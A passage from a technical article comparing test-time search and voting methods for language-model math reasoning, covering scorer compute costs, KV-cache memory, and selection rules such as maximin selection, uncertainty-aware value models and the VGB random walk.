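| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 71.9%, 6.5 | 74.8%, 3.6 | 76.1%, 3.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 76.3%, 4.5 | 77.2%, 2.5 | 77.9%, 1.7 |

Gambit was more accurate than the hard vote with all three policies and used 47% to 61% fewer tokens. Its lead of 0.7 to 2.3 points over STEP is better evidence that branching helps, because both use the same scorer. The experiments do not include a soft vote over 256 independent solutions, so they do not show how much of the lead over the hard vote comes from weighting the votes.

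Continuing from a single good prefix can greatly raise the success rate on a hard problem. On one AIME 2025 problem, Yang and colleagues paused 64 solutions partway and generated 64 continuations of the highest-scoring one, which raised the success rate from 6.2% to 87.5%. They chose this problem as an illustration, and they warn that committing to one prefix can just as easily lead most of the votes to the same confidently wrong answer.

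Their own system ran into a version of this problem. When the processor ran out of memory and dropped some solutions, the search refilled their places from the top one or two prefixes. When this happened often enough, most of the solutions shared the same ancestry and accuracy fell. They fixed it by keeping dropped solutions in the ranking until the search would have deleted them anyway.

### Tokens, scorer calls and waiting time

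A fair token count includes every token the policy generates, even in branches the search later discards. It counts a shared prefix once, because the policy generates it only once. For Phi-4 on AIME 2026, the median finished Gambit solution contained 5,200 newly generated tokens, compared with 14,500 for an independent sample. The rest of the Gambit solution's text came from its parent branch.

The LiteSearch figures leave out scorer calls because the scorer outputs only one number. But the scorer still has to read the text, and reading a token takes about as many arithmetic operations as generating one with a model of the same size. Including the scorer would at least double the computation in the LiteSearch experiments that use Llama3-8B as both policy and scorer. The increase is even larger if the scorer starts again from the question at every step. For a solution with four equally long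 steps, it would then read 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 steps' worth of text instead of 4.

The estimate of well under 1% for value-guided search is also too low. Wang and colleagues allow for four scorer calls per solution but count each call as if the scorer read a single token. If the scorer reads all 16,384 tokens of a full-length solution once, it needs as much computation as a policy of the same size, or about 11% as much as the 14-billion-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter PRM would need nearly five times as much as the smallest policy. A soft vote without search also has to score every solution, so search adds little computation if the scorer can reuse its earlier work. A hard vote needs no scoring, so it is more competitive than it looks from token counts alone.

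Scoring takes a smaller share of the time than of the computation, because a processor can read many tokens at once but has to generate each solution one token at a time. For the same reason, a method that saves tokens may not answer sooner. With enough memory, a processor can generate twenty independent solutions in parallel, so a soft vote takes about as long as its slowest solution. LiteSearch needs each round of scores before it can choose the next prefix, and it may run up to 100 rounds. If a question fails the threshold, the vote then adds further delay. Starting the vote alongside the search would remove that delay but waste the vote's tokens on every question that the search answers well.

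With many long solutions, memory becomes the bottleneck. A language model stores intermediate results for every token so far in a *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them, and branches that share a prefix also share its part of the cache. Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ETS*, ran beam search and REBASE with the same number of candidates. The two needed similar computation, but REBASE took much longer because its branches had less in common and filled more memory. Beam search collapsed onto a few similar branches, which made it faster but less accurate.

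Shared steps therefore make a search faster but its votes less independent. Hooper and colleagues tried to keep the useful differences by grouping steps with the same meaning, removing duplicates, and favouring branches that share memory. With Llemma 34B and 256 candidates on MATH500, their method cut the cache by a factor of 1.8 and answered 1.4 times as many questions per hour as REBASE, with accuracy of 52.8% against 52.0%. Widening REBASE's search from 64 candidates to 256 did not consistently improve accuracy, which rose by 1.2 points with Llemma 34B and fell by 1.0 with Mistral 7B.

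The Gambit experiments also show that generating fewer tokens doesn't always take less time. On one problem, 256 independent solutions filled the memory of a large processor, and the resulting queue roughly tripled the waiting time. Gambit was more than twice as fast as independent sampling on average. STEP generated more tokens than Gambit but was sometimes slightly faster, because it ended many solutions early while Gambit kept long ones going. With the DeepSeek model on AIME 2026, the median finished solution was 35,800 tokens long under Gambit, including inherited text, and 16,500 under STEP.

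### Choosing a design for a budget

The scorer should be tested before any of these designs is built. The test compares a hard vote with a soft vote on a few hundred problems with known answers, using the same independent samples from the policy that the search will use. If the soft vote is no better, the scorer adds nothing to the vote and is a risky guide for a search, so the hard vote is the better choice. The soft vote is most likely to show no gain on problems harder than those the scorer was trained on. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that choosing the highest-scoring solution could beat a hard vote on MATH if the reward model was strong, but that the hard vote did best on a harder mix that included AIME and olympiad problems.

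A small pilot can determine how many samples a hard vote needs. Yu and colleagues drew four solutions per question, measured how strongly their correctness was correlated, and stopped adding samples where the formula predicted little further gain. On GSM8K, this meant using 6 to 10 solutions, depending on the model, which kept at least 98% of the accuracy reached with 32 solutions.

If the soft vote is clearly better, the token budget suggests which design to try first:

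| Budget per question | Design to try first |
|---|---|
| About 4 full solutions | Search that returns one answer |
| About 5 to 8 | Search with a fallback vote |
| 32 or more | Soft vote over search results, with several trees at the larger budgets |

The first two rows are based on LiteSearch and short word problems, where search alone used about as many tokens as four sampled solutions, and adding the fallback raised this to the equivalent of 5.5 to 7.5 solutions. The last row is based on REBASE, value-guided search and Gambit. There is little evidence for budgets of 8 to 32 solutions, where an ordinary soft vote is a reasonable choice because it needs no tuning. A soft vote is also the better choice at any budget if waiting time matters more than tokens and the solutions fit in memory together.

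A useful test before adopting a search is to compare it with a soft vote that uses the same scorer and the same total computation, including scorer calls. Many published comparisons use a hard vote instead, so the gains they attribute to the search might have come from weighting votes by score alone.

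## Keeping good branches alive during the search

A final vote cannot recover the correct answer if the search has dropped every prefix that leads to it. Several methods therefore hedge earlier, when the search selects which prefixes to keep. Most of them change only how the search uses the scores, not the policy or the scorer.

### Random selection and trial continuations

Yu and colleagues attribute guided search's loss of coverage to selection failures. In their 2025 work on scaling flaws, they tried two simple remedies. The first replaces strict ranking with random sampling, weighting each candidate by exp(score ÷ T), as in REBASE.

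In the house-flipping example, the cost prefix scores 0.62 and the better increase prefix scores 0.33. With T = 0.2, a single draw picks the increase prefix 19% of the time, while a greedy search never picks it. If the pool holds eight copies of each and the search draws four without replacement, it keeps at least one increase prefix 65% of the time. Strict ranking would keep four copies of the cost prefix. But when the scorer ranks two candidates correctly, a single draw at these scores still picks the worse one 19% of the time.

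The second remedy is to test each candidate before choosing one. The policy generates one full continuation from every candidate, and the scorer rates the finished solution. Scores for finished solutions are usually more reliable than scores for partial ones, but a single continuation is a noisy test. Suppose two prefixes have values of 0.6 and 0.2, and the scorer judges finished solutions perfectly. With ties broken at random, one continuation from each identifies the better prefix only 70% of the time. In the experiments, the same model guided the search and scored the finished solutions, so it can overrate the same mistake both times.

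Yu and colleagues measured selection accuracy, or how often the search keeps a viable candidate when one is available. Random selection raised this accuracy by up to about 11 points on problems from difficulty levels missing from the scorer's training data. Trial continuations raised it less. These figures measure single selections rather than final answers, and the study did not test either remedy with a vote.

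Random selection needs no extra tokens, but trial continuations need many. A search that writes 64 candidates at each of ten equally long steps generates 640 steps in all. Completing every candidate adds another 2,880 steps, so the search generates 5.5 times as much text. It would be sensible to let the trial solutions vote as well, since the search has already generated them.

### Value models that estimate their own uncertainty

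Sampling prefixes by score alone treats a score of 0.33 the same whether the estimate is certain or uncertain. In their follow-up paper, Yu and colleagues train a value model that distinguishes these cases by producing a range of estimates for each prefix. The range is wider when the prefix is less like the training data.

An ordinary value model turns a prefix into a list of internal features, x, and computes one score from them. The new model adds a random term:

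v = x·b + x·(W + W₀)·ζ

The first part, x·b, is the average estimate. In the second part, W₀ is a fixed table of random numbers, W is a learned table, and ζ is a fresh random vector for each draw. During training, W learns to cancel W₀ on prefixes like those in the data, so the random term shrinks there. On unfamiliar prefixes, W cancels W₀ poorly, so the estimates stay spread out. The model trains on the same labelled solutions as an ordinary value model, and each extra draw takes very little compute because x needs computing only once.

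To select b prefixes, the search draws one ζ, scores all the candidates with it and keeps the highest-scoring one. It repeats this with new draws until it has b different prefixes. Suppose the cost prefix has an average estimate of 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the increase prefix has 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two estimates vary independently, the increase prefix wins about 8% of the draws. If its standard deviation were also 0.05, it would win about one draw in 50,000.

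On GSM8K with Mistral 7B, this search covered 90.5% of the problems with 16 finished solutions, compared with 85.8% for ordinary value-guided search. It was also 5.5 points ahead when both searches chose 16 prefixes from a pool of 256, the largest pool in the study. With only one finished solution, its coverage was lower, at 67.8% compared with 75.4%. Randomly drawing a weaker candidate does more harm when the search keeps no others.

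The 90.5% is about the same as the 90.8% for repeated sampling, so the new selection rule recovers coverage that the guided search had lost. But someone who only wanted coverage at 16 solutions could get it with much less computation by sampling without a scorer. The study measured only coverage, so it is unknown whether a vote over these solutions would beat a vote over independent samples.

Results for the paper's other selection rules indicate that part of the gain comes from choosing at random, not just from the uncertainty estimates. Ranking candidates by average estimate plus standard deviation did worse than the ordinary value model, probably because it favoured the most uncertain candidates whatever their average. Ranking them by their probability of being the best did better than that, and random draws did better still. The experiments do not include a comparison with the simple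 lottery using an ordinary value model, which would separate the effect of randomness from that of the uncertainty estimates.

The method cannot correct an error that the value model makes confidently. Yu and colleagues also found it ineffective on MATH, where their value model was weaker. They recommend improving the scores before adding uncertainty to them.

Gan and colleagues instead changed what the scorer learns. For each step, their PRM estimates the chance that the step introduces an error and the chance that it repairs an earlier one, so a prefix can regain a good score after a mistake. When they set the repair chance to zero, average beam-search accuracy on two mathematics datasets fell from 72.2% to 68.9%. Unlike the selection rules in this section, their method requires training a new PRM.

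### Penalising near-copies

Because the scorer tends to make the same error on similar prefixes, a beam of 16 rewordings of one step still depends on a single judgement. Joo and Klabjan therefore choose the kept prefixes as a group. Their method, maximin selection, looks for the group of m prefixes with the largest

(sum of the scores) − B × √(sum of all pairwise similarities)

The similarity of two prefixes is 1 if the PRM represents them identically and approaches 0 as their representations diverge. The sum includes each prefix paired with itself and counts every other pair twice. The sum is therefore 16 for four identical prefixes and 4 for four unrelated ones, which gives penalties of 4B and 2B.

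Suppose a search keeps two prefixes, B = 1, and the cost prefix and the increase prefix have a similarity of 0.2. Two copies of the cost prefix get 1.24 − 2.00 = −0.76, while one of each prefix gets 0.95 − √2.4 ≈ −0.60. The search therefore keeps one of each, even though the increase prefix scores far lower. With B = 0, the method is ordinary beam search.

Joo and Klabjan assume that the scorer's error changes smoothly between similar prefixes, with B limiting how large and how abrupt the errors can be. Under this assumption, they prove that the penalty is the largest possible error in the group's total score. Subtracting it gives the lowest true total consistent with the scores, and the method picks the group for which this minimum is highest, hence the name. The guarantee covers the group's total, but a search needs only one viable prefix to survive. The guarantee also depends on B, which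 is unknown in practice. The experiments set B from how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution, which Joo and Klabjan present as a rule of thumb, not an estimate of the true limit.

They tested the method with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, using the same policies and budgets as in their comparison of guided beam search with best-of-N. The differences below are in percentage points:

| Policy and problem set | Candidates | Maximin | Compared with guided beam search | Compared with best-of-N |
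|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 16 | 88.9% | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| | 64 | 89.3% | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 16 | 76.8% | +4.4 | +1.6 |
| | 64 | 78.8% | +2.2 | +2.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 16 | 89.8% | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| | 64 | 91.2% | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 16 | 63.8% | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| | 64 | 70.2% | +3.8 | +4.4 |

The paper's headline figure is much larger, an average improvement of 17% to 35% over PRM-guided beam search. That is a relative gain, and it includes AIME 2024 and 2025, where a few problems make a big difference. With the Qwen policy and 16 candidates, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, an 88% relative gain but only about 2.3 more problems out of 30, averaged over three runs. The published accuracies do not quite reproduce the headline range. Averaged over the four problem sets, the relative gains for the two policies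 are 28% and 26% with 16 candidates, but only 3% and 9% with 64.

The point differences on GSM8K and MATH500 are a better guide to what a user could expect. They are modest but fairly consistent. Selection takes almost no extra computation because the PRM has already computed the representations. With 16 candidates, it added 0.27% to the running time.

Maximin selection was also less sensitive to added noise. In the test described earlier, noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowered its accuracy by 1.4% of the original level, compared with 12.7% for ordinary guided beam search. This is slightly surprising, because the noise was independent for each score, whereas the penalty targets errors that similar prefixes share. Perhaps a varied group is a safer choice when the scores rank candidates poorly. On the same 100 problems, small changes to the method changed its accuracy by several percentage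 points. For example, accuracy ranged from 71% to 78% with fixed values of B between 0.03 and 1, compared with 79% for the adaptive rule.

The main comparisons include neither a hard nor a soft vote. The closest method to a vote is a version of best-of-N that gives a small bonus to solutions resembling the others, and maximin beat it in all eight comparisons on GSM8K and MATH500.

### Walking back up the tree

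Rohatgi and colleagues propose a procedure called VGB that, unlike beam search, can undo any step. It generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced in 1989 for approximate counting.

The walk starts at the question and moves through the tree of prefixes. From any prefix it can add a step or delete the last one, with these weights:

- adding a step: the policy's probability of writing that step × the score of the longer prefix
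- deleting the last step: the score of the current prefix

The weights for all possible next steps add up to the average score one step later. If every score were exact, this average would equal the current prefix's value, so the walk would be equally likely to go forward or back. If the next steps score lower on average than the current prefix, the walk becomes more likely to go back.

In the house-flipping example, suppose the continuations of the cost prefix score 0.31 on average. The walk then backs out of the cost prefix with probability 0.62 ÷ (0.62 + 0.31), or two-thirds. If the continuations of the increase prefix average 0.49, the walk goes forward from there with probability 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.33), or about 60%. The second step's scores now help correct the choice, although the first step's scores are still misleading.

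In the long run, the walk visits each finished solution in proportion to its final score times the policy's probability of generating it. Intermediate scores cancel out because the same quantity governs movement in both directions along each branch. Errors in these scores affect how long the walk takes, but not which finished solutions it eventually visits most. If the final score is 1 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, the only finished solutions the walk visits in the long run are correct.

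The main theorem says how long is long enough. It assumes an exact final check, and that every earlier score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, above or below. For a solution of H steps, the walk then needs a number of moves that grows as

H² × (1 + ε)⁴

apart from logarithmic terms. After that many moves, the finished solutions it reaches follow almost exactly the right distribution. The walk may stop at an unfinished prefix, however, and repeating it until it ends at a finished solution raises the total to about H³. A modified version brings this back to H².

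The number of moves grows with the square of the depth because the search wanders back and forth. With exact scores, it is equally likely to add a step or remove one, so it takes 100 moves on average to first reach a depth of ten. About 55 of those moves add a step, while a search that never went back would need ten. The number of moves still grows far more slowly than the number of attempts needed when sampling whole solutions until one passes the check, which can grow exponentially with solution length.

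The assumption about the scorer is strictest for nearly hopeless prefixes, where errors matter most for misranking. If scores must be within a factor of two of the true value, a prefix with a value of 0.5 may score anywhere from 0.25 to 1, but one with a value of 0.001 may score at most 0.002. If a scorer gives that second prefix 0.62, then 1 + ε is 620, and the bound on the number of moves grows by a factor of about 150 billion. The theorem's guarantee is therefore useful when a scorer makes many moderate errors, but of little use when it badly overrates a dead end.

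A second theorem allows a learned final score and requires a bound only on the average error along the kinds of solution that the walk should find. Its guarantee is weaker: all but a share δ of those solutions appear with a probability within a factor of 48H(1 + ε)² ÷ δ of the proper one. With H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, this factor is 19,200. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest adding best-of-N to pick out good solutions, but that again requires an accurate final score.

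None of the VGB experiments involves mathematics. In one, a small language model completed strings of nested brackets after an unusual opening, with a value model trained on 10,000 completions. At a similar number of policy queries, none of the methods tested that choose among several short blocks was both more accurate and more varied than VGB. On the task with the letters a, b and c, where small errors accumulate, VGB stayed closer to the target distribution than one-way sampling, and its advantage grew with the length of the string. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the proper distribution of lengths better than one-way sampling, but the two were about equal on variety and on the types of data in the tests.

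Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that these benefits mostly required extra computation. Their implementation also stops at the first finished solution instead of walking for the full number of moves. This saves time but can bias the result, so the theorem does not strictly apply.

### Spending less on similar steps

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, also use similarity, but to decide how much compute to allocate. They ran a PRM-guided beam search on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared continuations that started from the same prefix. Most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical. The more similar the continuations were, the fewer distinct answers they reached.

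The method measures how much the candidate next steps from one prefix differ, then rescales this figure against the other prefixes in the search. If the result is below 0.5, the search keeps only the two highest-scoring candidates and generates two continuations of each. Otherwise it keeps all four and generates four continuations of each. Similar steps therefore lead to 4 new candidates instead of 16.

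The word "uncertainty" in the title refers to this variety among the policy's steps. It doesn't measure whether the scores are right, and the scores still determine which two candidates survive. The method relies on similar steps leading to similar results, so that choosing wrongly among them matters little. This will sometimes fail, because two steps that differ in one digit look almost the same, but only one may be correct. If all four candidates share a mistake, the search also has fewer chances to find an alternative later.

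Accuracy on MATH500 stayed about the same in most settings, while the savings varied widely:

| Search and policy | Accuracy, before → after | Thousand tokens, before → after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM-guided beam search, Llama 8B | 59.3% → 58.0% | 8.1 → 7.3 | 10% |
| PRM-guided beam search, Qwen3-32B | 86.3% → 86.0% | 10.1 → 7.8 | 23% |
| REBASE, Llama 8B | 58.3% → 61.0% | 12.4 → 11.7 | 6% |
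| Separate trees, Llama 8B | 60.7% → 59.0% | 12.1 → 4.9 | 60% |
| Monte Carlo tree search guided by the policy's confidence, Qwen3-32B | 88.0% → 89.0% | 134.5 → 14.1 | 90% |

The paper's claimed savings of up to 90% come from the last row, where the original search was unusually wasteful. Savings of 10% to 30% are more typical for beam search. The accuracy differences are small, and for REBASE and the separate trees they are within the variation between runs.

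These accuracies come from a hard vote over the finished solutions, so this is the only method in this section that researchers have tested with a vote. In some cases fewer solutions reached the vote, apparently without much harm to accuracy, which fits the earlier calculation that near-copies add little to a vote. But the experiments do not compare the more efficient search with a vote over independent samples at the same token count.

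### Comparing these methods with a vote

| Method | Error it guards against | Extra tokens | Extra training | Use with a final vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final vote | Isolated errors in the scores of finished solutions | Several full solutions | None for a hard vote | – |
| Random selection | A good prefix that always ranks too low | None | None | Possible, not tested |
| Trial continuations | Misleading scores for unfinished solutions | One full continuation per candidate | None | Possible, not tested |
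| Uncertainty-aware value model | Low scores for good but unfamiliar prefixes | None | A new value model, on the same data | Possible, not tested |
| Maximin selection | The same error in many similar prefixes | None | None | Possible, not tested |
| VGB | Scores that later steps contradict | Many repeated steps | None beyond the value model | Possible, not tested |
| Budgets based on similarity | Spending on near-copies, not scoring errors | Fewer than before | None | Tested with a hard vote |

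"None" for tokens means no more tokens than an ordinary guided search with the same number of candidates. That search may already use more tokens than sampling for a vote.

The diagnostic tests described earlier can narrow the choice. If the finished solutions all branch from the same few early steps, maximin selection is easy to try. If the search mostly fails on problems unlike the scorer's training data, an uncertainty-aware value model addresses the cause more directly, provided the scores are already reasonably good. Random selection is the easiest to add and makes a good baseline for the other two methods.

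These methods change how often each answer appears, which can affect how votes should be counted. With VGB, finished solutions already appear in proportion to their probability times their score, so a soft vote over them would count the scores twice. As the number of samples grows, a hard vote over VGB's solutions approaches the same result as a soft vote over independent samples. VGB followed by a hard vote can therefore improve on an ordinary soft vote only when samples are limited, for instance when correct solutions are so rare that independent sampling seldom finds any.

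Maximin selection creates the opposite problem. A vote relies on the correct answer appearing more often than any other, and the penalty removes repetition. Suppose that six similar prefixes lead to the correct answer and two others lead to two different wrong answers, all with about the same score. A search that keeps three by score alone will probably keep at least two of the six, so the correct answer wins. Maximin selection may keep one prefix for each answer, which produces a three-way tie. A soft vote could break the tie correctly if the final scores are accurate, but the result then depends on the scorer, whose errors the variety was meant to protect against.
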